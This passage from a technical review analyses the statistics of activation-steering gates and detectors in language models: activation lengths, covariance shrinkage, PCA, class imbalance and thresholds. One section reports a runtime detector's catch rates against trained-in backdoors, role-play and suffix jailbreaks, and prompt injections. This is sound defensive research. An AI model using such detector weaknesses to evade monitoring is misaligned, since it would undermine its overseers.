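Normalisation helped less for a variant of the detector whose score is the distance to the nearest class minus the distance to the centre of all training images. Its average error fell by 2.9 percentage points, from 41.8% to 38.9%. This suggests that part of the length effect cancels when a gate compares two distances, so the problem should be worse for single-centroid gates than for two-centroid gates.

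### Activation lengths in language models

Lengths usually vary much less in language models, at least at the last token. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that their standard deviation was only 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper therefore treats activations as points on a sphere, both for steering and for a gate that withholds steering from unfamiliar prompts. However, all the texts were questions and answers from TruthfulQA, so they had similar formats.

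*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) uses ten collections of text, including news, code, stories and scientific articles. For each model, the table shows the standard deviation of activation length as a percentage of the mean length, measured three quarters of the way through the model and averaged over the collections.

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
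|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 6.0 | 365 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 7.7 | 221 | 13.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2 | 479 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0 | 140 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 8.8 | 126 | 89.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 52.7 | 100 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.8 | 150 | 15.7 |

Token position makes the largest difference. Activation lengths vary enormously when all prompt tokens are pooled, mainly because of the first few tokens. A gate fitted on one kind of token may therefore work badly on another.

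The type of text matters less in most models. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the variation at the last token was 5% for biomedical questions and 13% for news articles. These figures describe variation within each collection, so they would not show a difference in average length between collections.

Gemma 2 9B is an exception, with variation of 17% to 88% depending on the text. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to the way Gemma normalises the output of each layer. Dalili and colleagues found at most 13% in the smaller Gemma 2 2B, so a developer would need to measure the model in use instead of assuming it behaves like others in its family.

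A variation of 5% can matter, because it is relative to the whole activation and the class difference may be much smaller. Suppose again that the offset has length 100, δ has length 5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If the offset's length varies by 5%, activations vary by 5 along it, as much as the distance between the centroids. This hardly affects the nearest-centroid gate when δ is perpendicular to the offset, but when the angle between them is 45 degrees, the gate's error rises from 0.6% to 25%. Either normalising the lengths or using LDA reduces the error to about 4%.

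Normalising activations should reduce accuracy only slightly. Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear classifiers for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment on seven models. Classifiers trained on normalised activations were about as accurate as those trained on the originals, while classifiers that used only the length did little better than chance. Length could still harm a nearest-centroid gate, which relies on class averages and, unlike a trained classifier, can't learn to ignore variation along the offset.

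### How much Gaussian shape matters

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) tested whether activation lengths in seven language models behave as high-dimensional Gaussian theory predicts. The standard deviation of the lengths was 2.3% to 3.6% of the mean, two to three times what independent Gaussian coordinates would produce. Guda also measured the excess kurtosis of the squared length, which is zero for a normal distribution and positive when extreme values are more common. Its average size was about 0.6, which Guda counts as a pass. But Guda used only 40 prompts per model, and a sample that small would give an average size of about 0.5 even if the distribution were exactly normal, so the test could miss a moderate departure from normality.

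Fereidouni and colleagues model each activation coordinate as a separate Gaussian. They cite earlier findings that activations related to a concept are approximately Gaussian, and note that they have too few examples to estimate the distributions without such an assumption. Even if each coordinate is Gaussian, their joint distribution need not be.

For a linear gate, the exact shape of the activation distribution matters little. The gate's score is a weighted sum of thousands of coordinates, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution unless a few coordinates dominate or many vary together. If the scores are not normally distributed, the developer can still choose the threshold from measured scores instead of a formula.

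A single-centroid gate is more sensitive to variation in the overall size of the noise. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, such a gate caught 30% of true cases with a 5% false-firing rate. If the size of the noise also varies by 5% from input to input, the same threshold gives a false-firing rate of about 37%. Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of measured distances, as Vogels and colleagues do, restores the 5% rate, but the gate then catches only about 8% of true cases. A gate that compares distances to both centroids is almost unaffected by this variation.

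### Which departures matter for a gate

The table shows how each property affects three kinds of gate.

| Property | Nearest centroid (Euclidean) | Fixed threshold on one cosine | Two centroids (Mahalanobis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared offset | No effect | Can hide the class difference | No effect |
| Unequal variances | Can cause large losses | Can cause large losses | Corrected |
| Extreme coordinate, constant | No effect | Acts like an offset | No effect |
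| Extreme coordinate, varying | Can dominate | Can dominate | Corrected |
| Varying length | Harmful if δ points partly along the offset | Mostly removed | Mostly corrected |

Most of these problems are easy to correct. Centring requires only one average, leaving out the first token requires no data, and normalising lengths requires one division per activation. Unequal variances harm a nearest-centroid gate the most and are the hardest to correct, because the correction requires an estimate of how activations vary within each class.

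## Are there enough examples to estimate the covariance?

Correcting for unequal variances takes a lot of data. LDA's formulas use the true covariance Σ, but the developer only has S, the covariance of the examples. At d = 4,096, S has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but developers fit many gates on a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

With fewer examples than dimensions, S has no inverse. Two classes with 200 examples each vary around their averages in at most 398 directions. In the other 3,698 directions S has zero variance, and LDA would have to divide by that zero. Inverting S takes at least 4,098 examples across the two classes.

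### How LDA's error grows with the number of dimensions

Even when S has an inverse, the inverse can be very inaccurate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. The eigenvalues of S should then all be 1, but in large samples they spread over the range from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². With two examples per dimension, that range is 0.09 to 2.9. LDA divides by these numbers, so it gives some directions up to 12 times the weight they should have.

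Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, worked out what this does to the error when d and n grow together at a fixed ratio below 1. Let Δ = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) be the true Mahalanobis distance between the centroids. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance and n/2 examples each,

error → Φ( −√(1 − d/n) · Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 4d/n)) )

The term 4d/n comes from noise in the centroids, and the factor √(1 − d/n) comes from noise in S. With unlimited examples the formula becomes Φ(−Δ/2), the ideal error.

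When Δ = 3 and d/n = 0.5 (8,192 examples at d = 4,096), the ideal error is 6.7%, but the formula gives Φ(−0.707 · 9 / (2√11)) = Φ(−0.96), or 16.9%. Noise in the centroids alone would raise the error to 8.7%, and noise in S alone to 14.4%.

| Examples per dimension | Examples at d = 4,096 | LDA error | Nearest-centroid error if Σ is spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 409,600 | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 40,960 | 8.2% | 7.1% |
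| 2 | 8,192 | 16.9% | 8.7% |
| 1.1 | 4,506 | 35% | 10% |
| 1.01 | 4,137 | 45% | 11% |

The LDA column holds for any Σ, but the last column shows the best case for the nearest-centroid gate. With exact centroids, LDA keeps √(1 − d/n) of the separation. In the earlier worst case for variances that differ by a factor of 9, the nearest-centroid gate keeps 60%, so LDA overtakes it at about 1.6 examples per dimension, or 6,400 examples. If the factor is 4, LDA needs about 11,400 examples to overtake it. The more unequal the variances are, the fewer examples LDA needs before using a noisy covariance estimate is better than ignoring the covariance.

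### Bickel and Levina's theorem

In *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, Bickel and Levina (2004) studied the case where dimensions far outnumber examples. The covariance estimate S then has no inverse, so they used the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which inverts S in the directions where the examples vary and gives all other directions zero weight.

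They considered every pair of Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, a Mahalanobis distance of at least c between the centroids, and variances between two fixed positive limits in every direction. They also assumed that a limited number of coordinates account for most of each centroid's length. As d/n goes to infinity, LDA's worst error over all these pairs approaches 50%, which is chance.

The proof uses a spherical covariance, where the examples vary in a random subspace that contains only a small part of δ. When that subspace spans 398 of 4,096 directions, the gate keeps on average no more than 31% of the separation. If Δ is 3, the gate's error is at least about 32%, even with exact centroids.

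Bickel and Levina compared LDA with the independence rule, another name for the earlier version of naive Bayes, which ignores correlations. Its worst error approaches

Φ(−c√K / (1 + K))

where K is the largest possible ratio between the biggest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. The result only requires n to grow faster than log d. With c = 3, the limit is the ideal 6.7% when K is 1, 11.5% when K is 4 and 18% when K is 9. Ignoring correlations loses a limited share of the separation however large d is, whereas the errors from estimating them accumulate as dimensions are added.

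The guarantee depends on K staying small. If every pair of coordinates has a correlation of ρ, K is (1 + (d − 1)ρ)/(1 − ρ), which grows with d, so the independence rule's worst error also approaches 50%. At d = 4,096, a correlation of only 0.1 gives a K of 456. Language models whose activations have a few dominant directions may be closer to this case than to one where K stays small. Fan and Fan also found that a rule that uses every coordinate can do as badly as guessing, because noise accumulates in the centroids, which is a reason to drop coordinates that carry no information.

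### Shrinking the covariance

Shrinkage is a compromise between trusting S and ignoring it. It mixes S with a spherical covariance:

Σ̂ = (1 − α)·S + α·a·I

Here a is the average variance per dimension and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Any α above zero makes the matrix invertible. The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates α from the examples:

1. Compute A = ‖S − aI‖²/d, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This measures how far S is from spherical.
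2. Estimate how much of A is sampling noise, using B = (average of ‖uᵢ‖⁴ − ‖S‖²)/(dn), where uᵢ is example i minus its class average.
3. Set α = B/A, or 1 if B is larger than A.

Suppose half of the true variances are 0.1 and half are 1.9. The true covariance's departure from spherical contributes 0.81 to A, and noise contributes about d/n. With 400 examples in 4,096 dimensions, α is about 0.93, so S has little influence. α falls to about 0.11 with 40,960 examples.

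Ledoit–Wolf chooses the weight that minimises the expected error in the covariance matrix, which may not minimise the gate's error. Friedman's regularised discriminant analysis (1989) instead chooses the weight by cross-validation. Its full version also mixes each class's own covariance with the shared one, so it can produce QDA, LDA, a nearest-centroid gate, or something in between. Sadeghi and Becker's directions w(λ) are the shared-covariance version, with α = λ/(λ + a). Their best setting for detection corresponds to α = 0.5.

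Wang and Jiang also derived the error of this kind of LDA. In the example with Δ = 3 and two examples per dimension, setting α = 0.5 lowers the error from 16.9% to 9.9% if the true covariance is spherical.

The diagonal covariance in naive Bayes is simpler still, because the developer only has to estimate 4,096 variances.

### How the estimators compare on activations

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) detects harmful prompts by computing an LDA direction at every layer and classifying how a prompt's score changes from layer to layer. On Llama 3.1 8B, its average F1 was 61.3 out of 100 with the plain inverse of S, 85.2 with a diagonal covariance and 86.3 with Ledoit–Wolf. With 100 training examples, the scores were 52.1, 78.3 and 79.6 respectively, and adding a fixed constant to the diagonal did best at 81.7. The plain mean difference scored 85.8 on the full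 data, so shrinkage mostly recovered the F1 lost by using the plain inverse, though combining all the layers may hide larger differences between single directions.

The covariance mattered more when Lee, Seo and Lim compared correct and hallucinated answers in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026). They used three models and three datasets, with roughly one to four training examples per dimension. The average AUROC was 0.834 for the mean difference, 0.920 for LDA with shrinkage, and 0.952 for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. When they first rescaled the activations to have equal estimated variance in every direction, logistic regression fell to 0.790, because the rescaling amplifies directions whose variance is small or underestimated.

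Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) used far more data in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They appended "True" or "False" to a model's answer and trained LDA to detect whether the added word was right. Increasing the number of examples from 20,000 to 1.22 million raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.61 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.60 to 0.63 for Qwen2.5 3B. Ledoit–Wolf then gave an α below 0.0001, and the results barely changed. The examples came from only 20,000 questions, so they contain less independent information than the same number of unrelated examples would.

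In the same study, ignoring correlations lowered AUROC on validation data from 0.61–0.77 with the full covariance to 0.52–0.65 with a diagonal one. For harmful prompts, by contrast, a diagonal covariance had come within about a point of Ledoit–Wolf. The task may explain the difference. Whether the added word is right depends on the combination of answer and word, so single coordinates may reveal little. A developer can't assume that a diagonal covariance is good enough without testing it on the condition in question.

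### What PCA can throw away

A developer can use principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the number of dimensions before estimating the covariance. With 50 components, the covariance has only 1,275 distinct entries, and 400 examples give eight per dimension. But as noted earlier, keeping only the top components can discard the difference between the classes.

Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 in 100 directions and 1 in the other 3,996, and that the centroids are 4 apart along one of the low-variance directions. With exact estimates, LDA has a 2.3% error rate. The 100 high-variance directions contain 71% of the variance, and the class difference contributes 0.03%. A developer who uses PCA to keep 70% of the variance keeps only high-variance directions, and any gate built on them has a 50% error rate. PCA would rank the informative direction above these only if the centroids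 were about 20 apart.

Real class differences can account for little of the variance. Lee, Seo and Lim found that the mean difference accounted for less than 3% of the variance in their data. In one of their comparisons, a method that chooses directions by how well they match the labels had an AUROC of 0.926, against 0.795 for one that chooses them by variance. In another, the scores were closer, at 0.941 and 0.929.

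The loss may not show up on data similar to the training data. Bhandari and colleagues retrained a small neural network on the leading directions of Gemma 2 2B's activations, using questions from the TriviaQA dataset. Cutting 2,304 dimensions to 64 lowered AUROC on new TriviaQA questions from 0.76 to 0.72. On PopQA, a dataset about obscure people and things, AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.58, and with 16 dimensions it was indistinguishable from chance. DSAS's five components passed a cross-validation test, but that test used texts from the training dataset, so it could not have detected this kind of loss.

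### GAPS: classifying one coordinate at a time

GAPS, from Fereidouni and colleagues, applies QDA to each coordinate separately, so it doesn't need to estimate correlations. It makes a separate decision for each coordinate, unlike naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from all coordinates to make one decision. GAPS acts only after another gate fires, so it can't correct that gate's missed firings, though it can limit the damage from false ones.

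A filter first removes coordinates that don't separate the classes. For each coordinate j, Fereidouni and colleagues calculate the AUROC of its value as a score for the unwanted class and keep the coordinate if

|AUROCⱼ − 0.5| > 7·√((n1 + n0 + 1) / (12·n1·n0))

The square root is the standard deviation that the AUROC would have if the coordinate carried no information. It grows as the number of examples falls, so the test is stricter with fewer examples. With 5,000 examples per class, a coordinate passes if its AUROC is below 0.46 or above 0.54. With 700, it must be below 0.39 or above 0.61. With 33 or fewer, no coordinate can pass, so the filter would not work on a set as small as the 32 texts per class used for DSAS.

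The filter also drops some coordinates that the next step could have used. These have the same average in both classes but different spreads, so their AUROC is about 0.5.

GAPS then applies its Gaussian test to the remaining coordinates at every token. It steers coordinate j if

p1(hⱼ) / (p1(hⱼ) + p0(hⱼ)) > 0.5

where p1 and p0 are Gaussian densities fitted to the unwanted and wanted classes. This assumes that both classes are equally likely beforehand. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest a lower prior for the unwanted class where most text is harmless, but leave testing it to future work. With a hard gate in front, equal priors are easier to defend, because the tokens that reach the test have already looked suspicious once.

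The table shows the results of adding each step to CAST and DSAS, with the same limits on lost capability as before. Toxicity is the percentage of outputs that are toxic, and concept mentions are given as a percentage of the number the unsteered model makes.

| Method | Toxicity, Gemma-3 4B | Toxicity, Qwen-3 1.7B | Concept mentions, Gemma-3 4B | Concept mentions, Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
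| No steering | 6.52 | 6.42 | 100 | 100 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| CAST + filter | 2.78 | 3.20 | 69.9 | 62.4 |
| CAST + Gaussian test | 3.06 | 2.16 | 46.4 | 61.8 |
| CAST + both | 2.14 | 2.12 | 49.5 | 61.4 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 | 68.0 | 66.4 |
| DSAS + filter | 2.06 | 3.18 | 71.3 | 63.9 |
| DSAS + Gaussian test | 1.26 | 1.86 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| DSAS + both | 0.48 | 2.32 | 53.1 | 59.2 |

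The Gaussian test helped in all eight combinations. The filter alone helped in six, and adding it to the Gaussian test also helped in six. Some differences are tiny. For example, the difference between 2.16% and 2.12% is 108 versus 106 toxic outputs out of 5,000. Fereidouni and colleagues chose the multiplier 7 after trying 5 to 9 on the combination that produced the 0.48%. But all five values gave between 0.40% and 0.70%, so the choice doesn't explain the improvement.

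### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints: diagonal within layers, full across them

A detector can also ignore correlations where there are too many to estimate and model them where there are few. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, did this with only 200 clean examples. Their detector blocks the response instead of steering it, but it makes the same kind of decision as a single-centroid gate:

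1. At the last prompt token, subtract each layer's activation from the next layer's.
2. For each layer, measure how far this change lies from its average on clean examples, using a Mahalanobis distance with a diagonal covariance.
3. Standardise the distances, which gives one number per layer.
4. Combine these numbers into one Mahalanobis distance, using a Ledoit–Wolf covariance across layers.
5. Block the response if the result exceeds the 90th percentile of the clean examples' scores.

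For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions per layer, the covariance across layers is a 32 × 32 matrix with 528 distinct entries, and 200 examples provide about six for each of its 32 dimensions. A full covariance within a single layer would have only about one example for every 20 of the 4,096 dimensions.

Min, Pham and Sun tested 56 combinations of model, task and backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. On average, 0.9% of attacks succeeded on Qwen2.5 7B, 0.7% on Gemma 2 9B, 1.3% on Qwen2.5 14B and 4.2% on Llama 3 8B. The averages for Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3 8B each exclude one model that misbehaved even without the trigger. Including those models raises the averages to 6.8% and 9.4%.

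The detector caught 92% to 100% of jailbreaks that use a well-known role-play template, 62% to 100% of milder role-play prompts, and 65.5% to 99% of jailbreaks with computer-optimised suffixes. It caught every prompt injection (an instruction hidden in material the model is processing) written as ordinary text, and 43% to 100% of those written as code and hidden among other code.

The detector wrongly blocked 12.5% to 15.7% of clean inputs in the backdoor tests, although its threshold was set to block 10%. When Min and colleagues scored each clean example, they left it out of the covariance across layers but still used it to calculate the averages and variances within each layer. These examples therefore scored slightly too low, which may explain part of the excess.

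### Matching the estimator to the data

The boundaries in this table are approximate because they also depend on how unequal the variances are. If a developer reduces the dimensions first, only the remaining dimensions count. Similar examples, such as many tokens from one text, provide less information than the same number of independent examples.

| Examples per dimension | Examples at d = 4,096 | Suitable estimator | Reason |
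|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | Under 400 | Class averages, or a heavily shrunk covariance if it does better on held-out examples | S has no inverse and is mostly noise |
| 0.1 to 1 | 400 to 4,100 | Ledoit–Wolf, or a weight chosen by cross-validation | S has no inverse but already contains useful information |
| 1 to 10 | 4,100 to 41,000 | Ledoit–Wolf, or a weight chosen by cross-validation | Plain LDA works but can make several times as many errors as necessary |
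| 10 to 100 | 41,000 to 410,000 | LDA with light shrinkage | With Δ = 3, plain LDA is within 1.5 percentage points of the ideal error |
| Over 100 | Over 410,000 | Plain LDA, or QDA if each class has this many examples | Shrinkage no longer changes much |

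## What happens when the condition is rare?

A condition can be rare in the fitting data, in the prompts the model receives, or in both. A gate fitted on few examples of the condition misses it more often than it should. If the condition is rare in the prompts, the gate's error rates stay the same, but most of its firings can be wrong. Lee and colleagues had thousands of examples of each class for CAST's harmfulness gate, but in a service where harmful prompts are rare, the gate could still misfire more often than it fires correctly.

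### Why the class with fewer examples looks farther away

The average of n examples, written μ̂, differs from the true centroid μ by a random error with covariance Σ/n. For a new activation h, averaging over that error gives

E‖h − μ̂‖² = ‖h − μ‖² + tr(Σ)/n

Here tr(Σ), the trace of Σ, is the sum of the variances of the d coordinates. The error is as likely to point towards h as away from it, but its squared length always adds to the total. It adds more for the class with fewer examples, so activations look farther from that class than they are.

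The nearest-centroid gate fires when the margin ‖h − μ̂0‖² − ‖h − μ̂1‖² is positive. With exact centroids, the margin averages ‖δ‖² when the condition is present and −‖δ‖² when it is absent. Estimating the centroids lowers both averages by

tr(Σ)·(1/n1 − 1/n0)

Suppose d = 4,096, every variance is 1, the true centroids are 10 apart, and the developer has 50 examples with the condition and 5,000 without it. The two error terms are 4,096/50 = 81.9 and 4,096/5,000 = 0.8, so the expected margin for the rare class falls from 100 to about 19. The centroid of the 50 examples is about 9 from the true one, almost as far as the true centroids are from each other.

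Huang, Tong and Zhao (2010), in *Bias-Corrected Diagonal Discriminant Rules for High-Dimensional Classification*, show that the margin is approximately normal in high dimensions. When the condition is present and all variances are 1, its variance is

4(1 + 1/n0)‖δ‖² + 2d·[(2n1 + 1)/n1² + (2n0 + 1)/n0²]

In the example, the margin has a variance of 734, or a standard deviation of about 27. When the condition is present, the expected margin is 18.9, so the gate fails to fire with probability Φ(−18.9/27.1), or 24%. When the condition is absent, the expected margin is −181, and the gate fires less than once in ten billion activations. With exact centroids, both error rates would be below one in a million.

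The effect is worse when the classes are closer together. If the centroids are only 4 apart, the gate misses 99.9% of true cases, while a gate that uses the exact centroids misses 2.3%. *New Hard-thresholding Rules based on Data Splitting in High-dimensional Imbalanced Classification* (Mojiri, Khalili and Hamadani, 2021) proves that LDA can fail in the same way even when the developer knows the covariance exactly. LDA's missed-firing rate approaches 100% and its false-firing rate approaches zero as the number of dimensions per rare example grows and the rare class's share of the data shrinks to zero, provided the separation between the classes stays small enough. If the number of dimensions is fixed, the problem disappears as examples accumulate.

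Simulations also show that the harm from imbalance depends on the number of variables. Blagus and Lusa (2010), in *Class prediction for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, trained classifiers on 80 samples and found that imbalance barely affected diagonal LDA when there were only 40 variables. *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data* reports that with 1,000 variables and the same number of samples, diagonal LDA assigned most test samples to the common class.

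### Correcting the bias

A developer can remove the average bias by subtracting tr(S)/n from each class's squared distance, where S is the covariance of the examples. In the example, this moves the threshold on the margin from 0 to −81, and both error rates are then about 0.01%. With centroids 4 apart, both error rates are still 21%, because the correction doesn't remove the other effects of an inaccurate centroid.

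For diagonal LDA, which divides each squared difference by an estimated variance, Huang and colleagues derive the unbiased distance

(n − 4)/(n − 2) · D̂ₖ² − d/nₖ

where D̂ₖ is the uncorrected distance to class k, nₖ is that class's number of examples and n is the total for both classes. The bias is larger for diagonal QDA, which estimates the variances separately for each class. Its corrected distance is

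(nₖ − 3)/(nₖ − 1) · D̂ₖ² − d/nₖ

The QDA rule also underestimates the sum of the log variances by about d/(nₖ − 1). In the 50-against-5,000 example, these errors together put the rare class at a disadvantage of about 174, compared with 81 for the nearest-centroid gate.

In one of Huang and colleagues' simulations, with 20 examples of one class and 100 of the other, the correction raised the average of the two classes' accuracies by up to 20.6 percentage points. It always improves accuracy on the rare class but lowers it somewhat on the common one. *High-dimensional quadratic classifiers in non-sparse settings* (2015) extends this type of correction to classes that are not Gaussian. Wang and Jiang show that a corrected threshold also removes the bias from full LDA. Regularised QDA can assign every input to one class when the data are imbalanced. To address this, Bejaoui, Elkhalil and colleagues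 (2020), in *Improved Design of Quadratic Discriminant Analysis Classifier in Imbalanced Settings*, give each class its own regularisation parameter and adjust the constant in the rule.

Choosing the threshold on held-out examples also removes the bias, because the bias shifts every margin by the same amount. Reusing the fitting examples does not work, because each one pulls its own centroid towards itself. The 50 rare examples used for fitting therefore have an average margin of 183, while new rare examples average 19. The 5,000 common examples average −183, so a threshold halfway between the two groups stays at zero and does not correct the bias. Huang and colleagues note that with few rare examples, even cross-validation gives an unstable threshold.

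### Does rebalancing help?

Copying the rare examples until the classes are equally large doesn't change a nearest-centroid gate, because the copies have the same average as the originals. Blagus and Lusa found that it also made almost no difference to most of the other classifiers they tested.

Discarding common examples cancels the bias but makes the common class's centroid less accurate. In the example, keeping only 50 of the 5,000 common examples gives error rates of 0.11%, about ten times the rates from correcting the bias and keeping all the data. Blagus and Lusa tested a harder case, with 4 samples of one class, 76 of the other and 1,000 variables. Their classifiers assigned every test sample to the common class. Training on 4 samples of each class gave about 70% accuracy in both classes, and a majority vote over many such random subsets gave about 85% for most classifiers.

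Repeating examples of a rare condition can help CAST, because a principal component depends on the class proportions. Lee and colleagues built gates for topics such as legal opinions from 700 prompts on the topic and 3,500 on other topics, and used each of the 700 five times to balance the classes. If a share π of the fitting examples has the condition, the difference δ between the class means contributes π(1 − π)δδᵀ to the pooled covariance. Repeating the examples raises π(1 − π) from 0.14 to 0.25, so the first component is more likely to align with δ. It doesn't make the topic's centroid more accurate.

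Researchers have disagreed about whether rebalancing the classes helps LDA. Xie and Qiu (2007) found that rebalancing ten real datasets improved AUROC, and argued from this that imbalance harms LDA when the classes have different covariances. *Do unbalanced data have a negative effect on LDA?* disputes this, reporting that rebalancing raised the median AUROC slightly but raised the median error rate by more. *Why Does Rebalancing Class-Unbalanced Data Improve AUC for Linear Discriminant Analysis?* (Xue and Hall, 2015) later investigated the cause of the AUROC gain.

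The two measures can move in opposite directions because rebalancing changes both LDA's direction and its threshold. For Gaussian classes with covariances Σ0 and Σ1, the AUROC of a linear gate is

Φ( wᵀδ / √(wᵀ(Σ0 + Σ1)w) )

The direction that maximises AUROC is (Σ0 + Σ1)⁻¹δ, which gives both covariances equal weight. However, *Detecting single-trial EEG evoked potential using a wavelet domain linear mixed model* (2015) points out that the common class dominates the pooled covariance when the data are unbalanced. For δ = (2, 2) and covariances diag(9, 1) and diag(1, 1), equal weights give an AUROC of 0.939. Using only the common class's covariance gives 0.936 if that covariance is diag(9, 1) and 0.876 if it is diag(1, 1).

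Rebalancing also moves LDA's threshold to where it should be if the classes were equally common, which increases the total number of errors when they aren't. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing the direction and the threshold separately.

*When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (Ma, Lyu and Zhang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about adding artificial examples of the rare class. If the model has the right form, the original data already lead to the best possible ranking of inputs, apart from sampling noise. If it has the wrong form, as LDA does when the covariances differ, changing the class balance can improve the ranking, which moving the threshold cannot do. Equal class sizes are not always best, though. *The effect of rebalancing on LDA in imbalanced classification* found that the best ratio for F1 depends on the original imbalance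 and the Mahalanobis distance between the classes.

### Setting the threshold for frequency and cost

Let π1 and π0 be the shares of inputs in use with and without the condition, and let c_M and c_F be the costs of a missed and a false firing. At an activation h, firing has the lower expected cost when π1·p1(h)·c_M > π0·p0(h)·c_F. Taking logarithms gives

ln[p1(h)/p0(h)] > ln(π0/π1) + ln(c_F/c_M)

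For spherical Gaussian classes, the rule in terms of distances is

‖h − μ0‖² − ‖h − μ1‖² > 2σ²·[ln(π0/π1) + ln(c_F/c_M)]

A plain nearest-centroid gate uses zero as the right-hand side, which is equivalent to setting both ratios to one. Zero is also correct if the ratios cancel, for example when the condition occurs in 1% of prompts and a missed firing is 99 times as bad as a false one.

The table shows the best thresholds for a condition that occurs in 1% of prompts, when the centroids are 3 standard deviations apart.

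| Cost of a missed firing ÷ cost of a false one | Threshold on the log density ratio | Missed firings | False firings | Share of firings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 51% | 0.12% | 80% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 23% | 1.2% | 40% |
| 99 (plain nearest centroid) | 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 12% |

When missed cases and false alarms count equally, the gate that makes the fewest errors misses half of all true cases. Practitioners often complain that classifiers trained on imbalanced data nearly always predict the common class, as *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (2026) notes. That behaviour may be right if both errors are equally bad, but for most safety gates they are not.

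Graded gates need the same shift. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues fitted DSAS's toxicity gate on equal numbers of toxic and control texts, so its probabilities apply to data in which the two are equally common. If only 1% of tokens were toxic, an output of 0.5 would correspond to a true probability of 1%, an output of 0.9 to 8%, and an output of 0.99 to 50%. Subtracting ln 99, or 4.6, from the classifier's constant b would correct this. It would also weaken steering on toxic tokens, so the harm from missing them still matters. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (Guéneau, Celisse and Delange, 2026) shows that changing only the class proportions in this way never changes the ranking of inputs.

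### Why most firings can be wrong

With CAST's gate, Qwen 1.5 1.8B refused 90.7% of harmful test prompts and 2.2% of harmless ones. Nearly half of the test prompts were harmful, so 97% of the refusals were correct. Now suppose that only 1% of prompts are harmful. The share of refusals that are correct becomes

(0.01 × 0.907) / (0.01 × 0.907 + 0.99 × 0.022) = 29%

The model already refused 45.8% of the harmful prompts without steering, so the gate would add only about 45 correct refusals in 10,000 prompts. It would also add 218 wrong ones.

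These figures are refusal rates, so they only approximate how often the gate fires. The earlier method of estimating firing rates from refusal rates gives about 83% for harmful prompts and 2.3% for harmless ones, which would make 27% of the gate's firings correct. Sampling error matters more, because the 2.2% refusal rate on harmless prompts comes from only 11 refusals in 500 prompts. The true rate could plausibly be from 1.1% to 3.9%, which would put the share of correct refusals anywhere from 45% down to 19%.

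If a condition occurs in 1% of prompts and a gate detects 90.7% of those, it must fire on fewer than 0.9% of the other prompts for half of its firings to be correct, and on fewer than 0.1% for nine in ten to be correct. AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common the condition is. With the same detection rate and a false-firing rate of 2.2%, F1 falls from 0.94 when the classes are equally common to 0.44 when the condition occurs in 1% of prompts. CAST's threshold search maximised F1 on balanced data, so it probably chose a threshold that makes the gate fire too readily when the condition is rare. Guéneau and colleagues instead choose the threshold that catches the most true cases while keeping the share of firings that are wrong below a limit.

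### Gates that test every token

A gate that tests every token has many chances to misfire. If it fires falsely on 0.1% of tokens, and the tokens are independent, the probability that it touches a harmless 500-token answer is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39%

For a 5,000-token answer, the chance of at least one false firing is 99%. To fire falsely in only 1% of 500-token answers, the gate would need a false-firing rate of about 0.002% per token.

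False firings are correlated within an answer because its tokens share a topic and much of their context. A crime gate might fire at many tokens in an answer about a crime novel and at none in an answer about gardening. The average stays at 0.5 false firings per answer, but they are concentrated in fewer answers. If they always came in runs of ten tokens, the gate would fire in about 5% of answers. If the gate always fired at either all of an answer's tokens or none, it would steer every token in 0.1% of answers.

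If tokens are independent and the gate stays on for the rest of an answer once it fires, it still affects 39% of harmless answers, but it steers 21% of the tokens across all harmless answers instead of 0.1%. CAST's gate also stays on, but it tests only the prompt, so longer answers don't give it more chances to misfire.

Correlation also affects gates that developers fit on averages and apply to single tokens, as in DSAS. If each pair of tokens in a text has a correlation of ρ, the average score over K tokens has a variance of

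σ²·[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

where σ² is the variance of a single token's score. With ρ = 0.3 and K = 100, single tokens vary 1.8 times as much as averages. For normally distributed scores, a threshold that fires on 1% of harmless averages would fire on about 10% of harmless tokens.

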